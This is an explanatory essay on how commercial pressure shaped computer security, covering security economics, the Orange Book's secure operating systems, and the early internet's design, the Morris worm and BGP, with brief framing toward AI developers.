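# Commercial pressure and safety in the spread of computing and the internet, with a comparison to AI

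## What commercial pressure means and why it might affect security

Computer security is the ability of a computer system to resist deliberate attack. It is one part of safety, which is freedom from serious harm that a technology causes, whether through attack, misuse or malfunction. In the 1970s most computers were large machines used by governments, universities and big companies. Over the next five decades computers spread to offices, homes, phones and eventually doorbells, and thieves, vandals and spies learned to break into all of them. Private firms, usually in competition with one another, were responsible for most of this diffusion (the spread of a technology among users and uses after its invention). Engineers and economists have argued since at least 1990 about whether competition and the pursuit of profit left computers less secure than they could have been.

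In December of that year, a panel of the US National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, concluded that the market "does not work well enough" to raise security as fast as the threats seemed to be growing, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Fears 'Major Computer Disaster'*. A decade later, forty specialists at a Washington think tank were still debating whether market forces would provide adequate security or government had to step in, as recorded in CSIS's *Market Forces and Government Action in Securing Cyberspace* (2000). The same question now arises with artificial intelligence, where a few frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, compete for customers and investment. The historical evidence is mostly about security, so applying it to the wider safety of AI requires separate support.

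Commercial pressure is the set of incentives that competition, revenue and cost create for a firm. These incentives can push its decisions toward or away from safety.

### How commerce can weaken or strengthen security

The most familiar complaint is that commercial pressure makes firms rush. Testing takes time, and a firm that takes the time may lose customers to a faster rival. The National Academies' *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well* (1991), a chapter of the panel's full report, described a market that rewarded security less than new functions and timely releases, which buyers could see and understand. A startup may also leave known flaws in place to launch before its funding runs out, as Vasek and Castellucci note in *Strategically Holding Back Bugs and Patches* (2025).

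Firms can also spend less on protection when someone else will bear the loss. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, gave medical payment systems as an example in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), a paper that helped found the economics of security. He wrote that when insurers rather than hospitals pay for these systems, the systems fail to protect patients' privacy whenever it conflicts with the insurers' wish to collect data. Patients bear the loss when their records leak, but they don't choose the system and have no say in its budget.

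Commercial pressure can also lead companies to conceal vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker can use to break a system's security, because they are bad publicity for whoever sold the system. Vasek and Castellucci report that the cryptocurrency project Iota publicly smeared researchers who had told it about a flaw, and that BitFi, which sold a device for storing cryptocurrency, responded to Castellucci with personal attacks. Castellucci demonstrated the break-in publicly, to put people off buying the device, and never gave BitFi the details. Castellucci is an interested party in the BitFi dispute, and a handful of anecdotes cannot show how common such conduct is. Such conduct also occurs outside cryptocurrency. Anderson (2020), in the textbook chapter *Economics*, describes the older dilemma of a researcher who reports a flaw privately, gets a lawyer's letter threatening an expensive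 lawsuit if he tells anyone else, and then watches the vendor do nothing.

Concern for reputation works against these pressures, because a firm that hopes to sell to the same people again can lose a great deal from a scandal. According to Anderson, annoyed customers drove Microsoft to halt development in 2003 and retrain its engineers.

Large customers can also insist on security. The US National Security Agency wanted a secure telephone, the STU-III, and had five prospective suppliers compete to design it. Three went on to make products, and according to the National Academies the price of secure voice and data communication fell from over $10,000 a unit to about $2,000. Competition helped security in this case because the agency knew exactly what it wanted and could judge whether it had got it.

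Some firms sell security as a feature. Anderson observes that people who pay more for an iPhone get better security than most Android users, though less choice of software. But the advantage may not last. The National Academies found that a vendor who released a secure product before its competitors had only a year or two to charge extra for it before customers expected the same from everyone. This discourages firms from going first, but if one still finds it worthwhile, customers benefit because the premium feature becomes standard.

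Companies sometimes design security features to guard against the customers who pay for them. Anderson cites printers that used cryptography to check whether a toner cartridge came from the printer's maker. If it did not, the printer quietly dropped from 1,200 dots per inch to 300, to deter customers from buying cheaper toner elsewhere.

### Network effects, lock-in and externalities

Anderson argued in 2001 that perverse incentives cause insecurity at least as much as weak technology does. He based this argument on standard economics of information markets.

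A network effect is the rise in a product's value to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is useless if nobody else has one and becomes more useful as more people get them. Operating systems benefit less directly. Developers write first for the most popular system, the larger choice of programs draws more buyers, and the additional buyers draw more developers. A firm with many customers can also undercut a firm with few, because the first copy of a program may cost millions to produce and the next copy almost nothing.

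A customer is locked in when switching to another product would cost too much. In an example from Anderson's textbook, an office of 100 people has paid $150 a head for Microsoft Office, or $15,000 in all, and a free rival exists. If retraining staff and converting files would cost less than $15,000, the office switches. If it would cost more, the office stays, and the vendor can raise its price. It follows that the value of a software company is the total of its customers' switching costs, a result due to the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

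Markets with these features tend to end up with one dominant firm, so getting ahead early is very valuable, and a few months' delay can cost a firm far more than a few months' sales. Anderson used this to explain the attitude he summed up as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He thought it perfectly rational wherever network effects are strong, though cynics attributed it to a moral failing in Bill Gates.

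Anderson also argues that to win such a race, a platform vendor has to please the developers who write for the platform, and security that no program can bypass makes their work harder. So the vendor has a reason to leave protection out even when adding it would take no extra time. Once the vendor has won, it can tighten security. Anderson sees this sequence in IBM's mainframe systems, telephone exchanges and the early mobile system Symbian, as well as in Windows. Lock-in frees the winner from the race, which should help security, but it also means that customers who are unhappy with the winner's security cannot easily leave.

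Firms have more reason to ship software early when it is cheap to repair afterwards. A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only the machines on which it is installed. Writing a patch costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million. The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* models a software firm's choice of release date mathematically and finds that a larger market makes it more profitable to release a buggier product early and patch it later. An earlier version (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) compares a monopolist with two competing firms. It finds that the competitor whose product offers customers more value releases earlier than the monopolist would, with more bugs, and then invests more in patching.

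In the model, the monopolist releases later and with fewer bugs, but waits longer than is best for society, because customers would have been better off with the flawed product sooner. Critics of the software industry tend to leave out this result, which means that a buggy early release does not prove the market has failed. Whether it has failed depends largely on whether the bugs hurt only the customers, who at least get the product in exchange, or other people as well.

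Harm to other people is an example of what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person or firm whose decision caused it. Externalities can also be good. *Information Security Economics* describes a 1997 study by Ayres and Levitt of Lojack, a system against car theft. Once enough owners in a city had installed it, car theft plummeted because the trade in stolen cars had become too risky, and owners without Lojack benefited too. An insecure computer on the internet has the opposite effect. Without its owner ever noticing, an attacker can add it to a botnet, a set of compromised machines under one person's control, and use the botnet to flood a website with traffic until it fails.

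Several well-known websites suffered such floods in early 2000, and *Managing Online Security Risks* (Varian 2000) traced the problem to incentives. Anderson reports Varian's point that a user might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect his own machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop that machine being used against Amazon or Microsoft. This kind of self-interest is not limited to companies, since the user is not trying to make a profit and his indifference does the same damage as a vendor's would.

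Varian thought it pointless to make users liable (legally responsible for the cost of a harm), because most of them have no idea how to prevent such an attack. He wanted the law to place liability on whoever can manage the risk best, in this case the operators of the networks the attack traffic comes from. The operators could then press their subscribers to install protection, or include it in the subscription.

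### The market for lemons

Externalities explain why people neglect the safety of strangers, but not why they so often fail to get decent protection for themselves. To explain that, Anderson used an argument from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. When buyers cannot judge quality, they will not pay for it, and good products are driven out of the market.

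Imagine 100 good cars for sale, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which is which and the buyers do not. A buyer who picks blind has an even chance of either kind, so on average a car is worth

½ × $3,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $2,000,

and the price starts there. It cannot stay there. The owner of a good car would lose $1,000 by selling at $2,000, so he keeps it, and only the lemons remain on offer. Buyers soon notice that every car for which they pay $2,000 turns out to be worth $1,000. The price drops to $1,000, and no good car changes hands at all, even though buyers would pay up to $3,000 for one if they could recognise it.

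Raising the proportion of good cars does not persuade their owners to sell in this example. If a share *q* of the cars is good, a buyer who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay $1,000 + $2,000 × *q*, which is less than $3,000 whenever *q* is below 1. Even with nine good cars in ten, the price is $2,800 and the owners of good cars refuse to sell. The effect is weaker if sellers value their cars less than buyers do. If the owner of a good car would accept $2,500, good cars still sell as long as at least three cars in four are good. The numbers change how strong the effect is, but not its direction.

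Software buyers are in much the same position as used-car buyers. A customer can see whether a program is fast, what it can do and what it costs, but not how many vulnerabilities it contains. A firm that spends an extra million on careful code can say so, but a firm that spent nothing can make the same claim. Customers can't tell which claim is true, so they won't pay either firm extra. During the 1990s, Anderson says, people bought the $10 antivirus program rather than the $20 one. A used car's quality is already fixed when it comes to market, but a software firm decides how secure to make its product, so the problem not only drives out careful sellers but also leads firms to stop being careful or never start.

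The lemons analogy is imperfect because the seller of a lemon knows it is a lemon, while a software firm may know only slightly more than its customers about the flaws in its own code. This makes the charge of deception weaker, but buyers still have no reason to pay for quality they cannot check.

Buyers lack assurance, which is evidence that a system's security works as claimed, as distinct from the security features it offers. Independent inspection could provide this evidence, but inspectors have incentives of their own. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, the vendor pays the laboratory, so it can shop around for the one that will ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about six disputed evaluations and found none of them satisfactory. That is one expert's experience, but Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, also cites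 a study in which Ben Edelman found that websites with a privacy certificate were more likely to invade their visitors' privacy than sites without one, because an easily obtained certificate is most attractive to the sites that most need to look trustworthy.

### When a firm will delay a release

A simple rule brings these arguments together. A firm has found, or suspects, flaws in a product that is ready to sell. It can ship now, or delay and fix them. If it cares only about its own profit, it delays only if

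*s* × *H* > *C*,

where *H* is the harm that the delay would prevent, *s* is the share of that harm which the firm itself would bear, and *C* is the profit it would lose by waiting. The firm's share can reach it as lost customers, compensation, fines or the cost of cleaning up.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Let the delay cost the firm $5m in profit and prevent $20m of harm. The break-even share is *C*/*H*, or 25%. A firm that would bear 40% of the harm saves $8m by waiting and does so. A firm that would bear 10% saves $2m and ships, leaving $18m of harm for other people. Someone who counted everybody's losses would probably want the delay in both cases. (Only probably, because customers also lose the use of the product while they wait, and because some of the firm's lost profit simply goes to a rival.)

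Each mechanism changes one of the terms. A race for a dominant position raises *C*, the cost of waiting, as it does in formal models of races between AI developers. If waiting would cost $15m rather than $5m, the break-even share rises to 75%, and few firms bear that much of the harm their products do. Externalities keep down *s*, the share of the harm that the firm bears. Successful concealment does too, because customers cannot punish a firm for a flaw they never hear about. Lock-in lowers *s* further, while reputation and liability raise it. Where customers insist on security and will wait for it, *C* shrinks and can even turn negative, in which case the firm gains by delaying, however little of the harm it bears. Patching lowers *H*, the harm that delay would prevent, if a prompt repair after release would prevent most of the damage anyway. If *H* fell to $4m and waiting cost $5m, even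 a firm that bore all the harm would not wait.

The share also depends on how a product reaches its users. *Patching the Cloud* compares software that customers run on their own machines with software that the vendor runs for them over the internet, and observes that the vendor bears more of the cost of defects in the second case. By itself, that favours a later release. But a vendor who runs the software can also repair it for everyone at once, which lowers *H* and favours an earlier release, so *s* alone does not determine the timing.

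The real *s* is smaller than the law might suggest, for two reasons. First, a company cannot lose more than it has. In the invented example, a startup with $3m in the bank can bear at most 15% of the harm, however strict its liability, so it ships the product. Second, individual people make a company's decisions. Vasek and Castellucci point out that engineers often choose whether to fix a flaw, and that a developer at a startup may leave one alone because nobody is likely to exploit it before he has moved to another job. His own share of the harm is then close to zero.

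The rule assumes that the firm can estimate *H*. In security it usually cannot do this well, because the harm depends on what attackers find and how they use it. Managers may honestly guess too low, and outsiders cannot distinguish this mistake from a decision to ship despite knowing the danger.

### Telling commercial pressure from other causes

A commercial product's insecurity therefore proves little about commerce, since software might be insecure simply because it is very hard to secure. Anderson himself gave an example. Suppose a large product contains a million bugs, and testing finds each one on average once in a billion hours. Testers will then find one bug per thousand hours. An attacker who spends 1,000 hours a year finds one. A vendor that spends 10 million hours a year finds 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so it will almost certainly miss the attacker's bug, however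 good its incentives are. (Anderson's text has 100,000 bugs and 10%, which does not follow from his inputs; the corrected figures strengthen his point.)

One solution is that a vendor could keep the part of the system on which security depends small enough to check completely. Anderson doubted that vendors would do this soon, because it would make applications harder to develop and the platform less attractive to developers.

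Government policy is another possible cause. An intelligence agency that discovers a way to exploit a software flaw can report the flaw or keep it for spying. In Anderson's example, an American agency can report a flaw in Windows and protect 250 million Americans, or stay silent and use it against 500 million Europeans and Japanese. Buyers' preferences are a third possible cause. Vendors told the National Academies panel that customers often described the security they would like but never said they would refuse to buy a product without it. This explanation is hard to separate from the commercial one, because customers who cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one may seem not to care about security.

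Comparing cases that differ in incentives but in little else can separate these causes. One way is to study a single firm before and after a new law or a customer revolt changes its incentives. The engineers and the code stay largely the same, so technical difficulty is a poor explanation for a sudden improvement in security. The weakness of this method is that attackers and tools also change over the same years.

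Countries sometimes set different liability rules for the same technology. In the classic case, cash-machine fraud, banks had to refund disputed withdrawals in some countries but not in others. Comparing such countries comes close to isolating *s*, as long as their crime and technology are otherwise alike.

One way to test whether competition weakens security is to compare markets with more and fewer rivals. Anderson's 2012 history cites work by Gaynor, Hydari and Telang, who found that US cities with competing hospital groups had significantly poorer information security practices than cities where one group had a monopoly. This is what we would expect if competition diverts money from things that patients cannot see. However, the finding is a correlation, and cities with several hospital groups are likely to differ from the others in size and many other ways. A lack of rivals does not guarantee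 security either. Windows had security problems even in its years of dominance, and a dominant vendor may still be selling the design it developed while competing for the market.

The last comparison is with systems that nobody built for profit. If universities and volunteers produce equally insecure software, profit cannot be the whole explanation. The history of Unix, an operating system widely adopted by academic computer scientists, offers mixed evidence. According to the National Academies, Unix originally had better security than most commercial systems in wide use. Academics, among whom security awareness was not widespread, then added ways to log in and run commands remotely. They were under no commercial pressure to do so. When Unix moved into the commercial market, customers demanded the same features, even though these features made a system harder to secure.

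## Secure operating systems that found few buyers, 1970 to 1998

If the lemons model explains why computers are insecure, a rich customer with its own experts should be able to buy secure ones. The US Department of Defense was such a customer, and for almost thirty years it tried to get shared computers that could stop users from reading secrets they weren't authorized to see. It first paid for research and later rated commercial products. These efforts produced very few highly secure systems, and those sold badly.

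### Why the military wanted a new kind of computer

Early computers ran one job at a time. According to Schafer's memoir *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*, people commonly believed that physical protection and background checks on staff kept the data safe enough. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals, with all their data in the same memory. Universities mainly needed to stop one program from overwriting another's data. The military also had to stop users from reading data they weren't cleared to see.

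The Air Force's Military Airlift Command mostly carried cargo and passengers on unclassified missions, but it occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. Steven Lipner recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that by 1970 the command wanted to manage those classified missions on its new mainframes while people without clearance kept using the machines. Lipner worked on this problem at MITRE, a research centre that advised the Air Force, and later for a computer maker.

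A task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation had been studying such requests since 1967. The Ware Report, classified when it began circulating in 1970, warned that current technology could not protect secrets on a machine open to uncleared users, and that ordinary commercial software was unlikely to do so either. Better protection did not look expensive. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) had estimated that a properly designed control program would probably cost at most 10% more than a minimally acceptable one (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997).

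In 1972 a second panel, under the consultant James Anderson (not the Ross Anderson of the previous section), gave the Air Force a plan for $8 million of research. The panel estimated that the lack of secure shared machines wasted $100 million a year. Teams that the military had hired to break into existing systems had always succeeded, so the panel saw little point in repairing holes one at a time. It assumed that once the research was done, the government would invite bids and suppliers would build what it asked for. Lipner is surprised, in retrospect, by how little the panel said about an industry that sold to a broad market and treated the government as one customer among many.

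### The security kernel and its rules

The Anderson Panel based its plan on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program. The mechanism must also resist tampering and be small enough to analyse and test completely. The software that does this job is called a security kernel. Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who proposed it, wanted to put the kernel directly above the hardware, so that a mistake elsewhere in the operating system could not let secrets out. MITRE's demonstration kernel had only about 1,000 instructions. In principle, this design avoids Ross Anderson's problem of the million bugs.

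The kernel also needs rules to enforce. Most systems use discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file decides who may use it. Under mandatory access control, the system labels every user and file and enforces the labels whatever the owner wants. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE developed the standard mathematical model of mandatory access control. Its two main rules are that users cannot read anything above their clearance, and that a program with access to secret material cannot write to a less secret file.

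The second rule guards against Trojan horses, programs that do something useful while secretly doing something harmful. If a general opens a Top Secret plan in a word processor that a spy has doctored, the program can read the plan because the general can, and it could copy the plan into an unclassified file for the spy to collect. The ban on writing downwards prevents this even if nobody suspects the word processor.

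The rule also stops some legitimate programs. The program that manages printing must handle documents at every classification level, and if it has Top Secret status, the rule forbids it to send an unclassified document to an ordinary printer's queue. Designers therefore exempted certain "trusted" programs, but they then had to check those programs too, which enlarged the security-critical part of the system. In SCOMP, a secure computer made by Honeywell, the kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and the trusted software outside it had roughly another 10,000.

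### From building systems to rating them

Schell's Project Guardian was meant to rebuild Multics around a security kernel. Multics was a time-sharing system that MIT and its industrial partners had designed with security as a goal, and Honeywell sold it commercially. The Air Force, Honeywell and the Pentagon's research agency ARPA shared the cost of Guardian. But some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and headquarters never fully supported the funding. The cost-sharing arrangements collapsed, and the project ended in 1976, early in the design phase.

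MacKenzie and Pottinger suggest another possible reason, which is that the Air Force's leaders did not see why their service should solve a problem the whole department had. If so, this was an externality inside the government, and profit played no part in it.

Steve Walker became responsible for computer security policy at the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978. He led a change to a scheme in which the government would publish criteria and its evaluators would rate the ordinary products that companies submitted. Vendors disliked this less than building to government specifications. If buyers could trust the ratings, it was also a sensible remedy for a market for lemons, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. A new centre within the NSA ran the scheme and in August 1983 published the criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover.

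The table below summarises the Orange Book's classes and the evaluations that Lipner records for each.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Little or no protection | None listed |
| C1 | Discretionary access control | 1 |
| C2 | Finer discretionary control and a record of users' actions | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security rules, and a more structured design | 6 |
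| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification follows the model | 5 |
| A1 | The same, with formal proof using approved software tools | 4 |

Higher classes required more security features and more assurance, but even A1 did not require proof that the finished program matched its specification. Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built a leading program for checking mathematical proofs, called this a "travesty". Peter Neumann, who worked on secure systems at the research institute SRI, defended the omission. He argued that by the time anyone had proved a whole system correct, the vendor would have moved on by three or four versions, and that proof was best used to find faults in the design.

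The Orange Book's developers expected vendors to get a C2 rating quickly, add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then move to the higher classes that the military really wanted. Some of the staff called B1 "training wheels". But by 1990 only Multics and SCOMP had completed evaluation as general-purpose operating systems at B2 or above, and Multics's vendor was about to discontinue it. Of the 76 evaluations by 1998, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only 15 were at B2 or higher. These figures slightly overstate the number of secure operating systems, because they include databases, network components and repeat evaluations of the same product.

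### Slow evaluations and few sales

Getting a rating took a long time. One member of the centre's staff told the National Academies panel of 1991, "We don't speed things up." The panel found that the centre was completing about five evaluations a year, often with evaluators who had little or no experience of complex systems. A product took three to six years from development to release, and newer technology had often replaced it by the time it was rated.

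Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the Orange Book meant. An early draft had used IBM's RACF, an add-on for mainframes, as an example of a C2 product, but RACF got only a C1 rating in 1984. People at the time thought this was because it didn't ensure that new files held no remnants of deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that protection would slow the system too much. A competing product included it and got C2. Evaluators later demanded extensive design documents even for C2, so vendors paid people to write documents that their developers didn't use.

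MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Development and evaluation made secure systems expensive and out of date, so customers bought something else, and low sales made each system still more expensive. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When it planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. Honeywell gave up further formal proof and aimed for B3.

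### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, one of the largest computer makers of the time, came close to selling an A1 system for its VAX computers. The system's security kernel was a virtual machine monitor, a layer of software that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine could run its own operating system, and the kernel kept the machines isolated from one another.

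Digital started the project in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984. To prevent spies from tampering with the code, the developers kept their machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, with no connection to the company's network. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements, compared with MITRE's 1,000 instructions. Outside customers began full field tests in late 1989. The tests went very well and the team was confident of an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled the product in 1990.

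*Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) reviews the system's design and the reasons for its cancellation. Lipner, who ran the group and decided to cancel the project, cites that review in his own history and attributes the cancellation to an insufficient market. In an earlier account, which MacKenzie and Pottinger quote, he said that cancelling was a better business decision than shipping an unprofitable product. The VAX model that the system ran on was slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in an office, and potential users complained. Most customers were also moving from time-sharing to workstations, computers that each served one person. Digital had plans to address these problems but doubted that sales would ever repay the cost.

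Some of Lipner's colleagues thought there were enough potential users. Digital never put the system on sale, so the disagreement cannot be settled. Lipner was also defending his own decision, but some of his reasons had little to do with whether customers wanted security. A product that took eight years to reach field testing was bound to have trouble in the computer market of the 1980s.

Lipner also blamed export controls, which he thought would have interfered with sales even to close NATO allies. The government wanted companies to build B3 and A1 systems, but it reviewed their export case by case. The National Academies panel found that the government had granted every application over the previous three years, on average 15 a year, and that about half involved American companies sending technical information to their own subsidiaries. Vendors could still lose sales to delay and uncertainty,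 at a time when many earned half their revenue or more abroad, and the figures do not include sales that nobody attempted. The panel could not measure any such losses, but it concluded that a high rating was not in itself a reason to treat a computer as military technology.

IBM also gave up on a secure system that worked. In the mid-1980s it built a version of Xenix, a Unix system for personal computers, to meet class B2. Instead of continuing to market the system, IBM gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a consulting company that Walker had founded, which later completed two B2 evaluations. IBM had already paid for the development, so it probably expected very little from future sales.

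### Whether customers were rejecting security

Customers had good reasons to reject some secure systems. The US Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment tested the Bell–LaPadula rules on email at several levels of secrecy. Lipner reports that the system was almost unusable and that people found it hard to use securely. These were military users with real secrets, so commercial indifference cannot explain the result. Designers could make such systems practical by allowing exceptions, but the exceptions weakened the mathematical guarantee. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005), a guide to multilevel security, the most demanding customers in the armed forces and intelligence agencies rarely got the protection they wanted.

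Companies mostly had different worries from the military. A bank cares more about someone altering its records than about someone reading them, and it has no equivalent of Secret and Top Secret clearances. The National Academies panel described a typical case in which an employee with legitimate access to billing records reduced certain customers' bills for a fee. Secrecy labels would not stop him, but a good record of his actions might catch him. The panel also heard of a customer who told a salesman that he didn't need what the Orange Book required, then asked in his own words for two of its requirements, mandatory access control and full auditing. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that military jargon put off some potential buyers.

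The government itself demanded less security than its speeches suggested. The panel looked at a small sample of 30 federal invitations to bid from 1989 and found that only 13 required access controls, six required auditing and five stated no security requirements. Even among the Defense Department's ten invitations, only five required adherence to official security standards. Vendors sometimes challenged strict requirements, arguing that they limited competition, and the Air Force dropped a C2 requirement for personal computers because no suitable product existed. Companies that had invested in security because of official promises had reason to feel misled.

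The panel gave several broader reasons for the market's slow growth. Most buyers had never experienced an attack and knew little about the risks. As shops did more of the selling, vendors heard less from users, and some retailers avoided security products because the subject dampened customers' enthusiasm. Software licences usually limited a customer's remedy to a repair, a replacement disk or a refund, so the vendor bore little of the harm from a flaw. The panel wanted Congress to consider moving some of this risk to vendors, though it warned that too much liability could discourage new products. It admitted that market data were poor and that it had relied heavily on its members' experience.

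### What "C2 by '92" achieved

By the late 1980s the evaluation centre was aiming for a lower level of security than before. A directive of July 1987 required federal agencies and their contractors to have C2 protection by 1992 on multiuser computers that held classified or sensitive information. The slogan was "C2 by '92". Vendors could usually meet C2 by adding features to the systems they already sold, and the requirement gave them a reason to do so.

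Vendors completed 20 evaluations between 1984 and 1990, then 56 between 1991 and 1998. The deadline had little visible effect, since vendors completed only six in 1992, and the peak came with 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. The totals cover all classes, and the computer industry was growing anyway, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to the directive. Lipner thinks the directive worked largely by default, because most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2 and government customers could hardly avoid buying one. C2 features later became common, but he leaves open whether vendors would have added them without the government's help.

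A C2 rating could also cover less than a buyer might expect. In 1996, the rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a machine with no network connection and its floppy drive disabled.

The NSA had more success with the secure telephone described in the previous section, partly because the government strengthened the network effect. In 1990 the Defense Department bought several thousand, most of them to lend to contractors. The government had far less influence over operating systems. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a later NSA project, describes the government market as far too small to influence successful vendors. The NSA also tried to add strong protection to commercial products with an encryption card called Fortezza, which lost out because of its cost, inconvenience and poor compatibility.

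Ratings were not good evidence of security either. In the late 1990s independent researchers began showing how to break into commercial products, and those that had passed evaluation did no better than the rest, according to Lipner. Most had been evaluated at levels that required little assurance, so their results are weak evidence of how a system like Digital's would have fared. But they do weaken the claim that customers were foolish to ignore ratings.

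By then the Orange Book was being phased out. The American scheme had been open only to American vendors, and France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had drawn up their own criteria. The National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) compares these with the Orange Book. Vendors selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. In 1999 the Common Criteria, whose certificates many countries accept, replaced the American and European schemes. The new criteria also largely separated features from assurance, so a simple product could earn a high level of assurance without all the military features.

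Evaluation under the Common Criteria still involved long documents and arguments over interpretation, at least at first. In 2014 the American authorities concluded that broad evaluation of operating systems no longer justified its cost, and limited it to tests of specified features. Companies still take part. Microsoft (2025), for example, prepared a 251-page document for the evaluation of Windows 11 and related products.

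In a recent study for the series *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Stewart Baker calls security standards backed by testing "at best a partial success", but also the closest thing to an answer that anyone has found. Microsoft, which published the study, has an interest in how governments test its products. Lipner, who wrote his history soon after retiring from Microsoft, judged that the Orange Book had probably done more harm than good, because it diverted researchers and vendors into work on features that neither companies nor the government valued.

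## The internet before and after it opened to business

While the US Defense Department was trying to buy secure operating systems, its research agency, known at different times as ARPA and DARPA, was paying for the network that became the internet. Until the early 1990s, most of the people on that network worked in universities, laboratories and government. Companies supplied equipment and some had connections of their own, but nobody was competing to sign up the public. The early internet was still not very secure, which suggests that commercial pressure was not the main cause of insecurity.

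### What the designers wanted

David Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, set out the reasoning behind the internet's protocols, the rules by which its computers exchange data. Clark worked at MIT on their design. The basic aim was to join existing networks so that people on one could use the machines on another. Below that came seven goals, in order of importance:

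1. Communication continues when networks or the machines connecting them fail.
2. The internet supports several types of communication.
3. It accommodates different kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts of it.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Connecting a computer takes little effort.
7. Its managers can account for the resources that people use.

Security is not on the list. In comments he added in 2013, Clark found it "somewhat odd" that the word had not come up in his paper. The first goal comes closest, because a network that survives the loss of equipment will also survive some attacks. Clark mentions that military use implied a hostile environment, but when he discusses failures he never suggests that someone might cause them on purpose. When he drew up requirements for a new internet around 2008, he put security first.

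Commercial priorities can't explain the omission. Clark wrote that designers working mainly for business would have reversed the list, putting accounting for resources near the top and survival near the bottom. In 2013 he added that the designers had understood little or nothing about what would make the internet economically viable.

The paper gives one participant's view, so it cannot prove that nobody thought about security. Vint Cerf, who designed the core protocols with Robert Kahn, has said that he worked with the NSA in the mid-1970s on a secure version of the internet that used classified cryptography, which he couldn't share with his colleagues. Government secrecy may have kept some protection out of the public design.

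### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Cornell graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. He launched it from an MIT computer that he had broken into from his terminal at Cornell, according to Tom's Hardware's *On this day in 1988 the Morris worm slithered out*.

In *The Internet Worm Incident*, Eugene Spafford traced the break-ins to flaws in utility programs that came with Berkeley's version of Unix and its descendants. One flaw was in the program that handled email, and another in a program that looked up information about users. The worm also guessed passwords and used the remote commands that academics had added to Unix.

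The worm repeatedly infected machines that already had it, until the copies left little capacity for anything else. It did not delete or steal files. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, found that university experts had removed it from most sites within two days. The sites lost computing time and staff time but suffered no permanent damage. A few changes to the program could have made the damage far worse. According to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, cleaning up cost between $200 and $53,000 a site.

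The usual figure for the number of infected computers is 6,000, which GAO gave as an upper limit, but nobody counted them. According to Make Tech Easier, a popular technology site, people at MIT estimated that the worm had infected a tenth of their own machines and applied that share to the whole network. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, put the network at 60,000 computers, which gives 6,000. But GAO pointed out that MIT may have had an unusual proportion of vulnerable machines. It also reported an estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 by a Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the network. Donn Seeley, who worked out the program's internals, wrote only of "hundreds or thousands" in *A Tour of the Worm*. The common claim that the worm infected a tenth of the internet is therefore little more than a guess. By the low Harvard estimate, the share would be less than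 2%.

Universities had written much of the vulnerable software and distributed it for almost nothing, so its flaws did not come from a race to sell it. But commercial firms passed them on. The worm attacked VAX computers from Digital and Sun-3 workstations from Sun, both of which ran versions of the Berkeley software. A manufacturer could have checked the code before selling it, but before the worm its customers had little reason to ask for that, and they would have had trouble telling whether it had been done.

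During the outbreak, no organisation was responsible for collecting information or distributing repairs. Before the end of the year, DARPA set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to do both. CERT took reports of vulnerabilities, worked with vendors on patches and warned users. DARPA could pay for this on everyone's behalf, while a single company would have struggled to justify the expense because most of the benefit would have gone to other firms' customers.

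### Routing on trust

Two months after the worm, engineers designed a protocol that still directs traffic between the internet's networks. The protocol it replaced worked only if the networks formed a tree, with no loops in the connections, which limited how the internet could grow.

In January 1989, Yakov Rekhter of IBM had lunch with Kirk Lougheed and Len Bosack of Cisco, a router maker, at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards. Rekhter recalls in a foreword published by O'Reilly that they outlined a replacement routing protocol, BGP, on three napkins. In less than a month they had two working versions that could communicate with each other. In *The story of BGP?*, a member of the working group remembers that his colleagues had considered one of BGP's main ideas and dropped it. He thought in hindsight that they had been "too timid".

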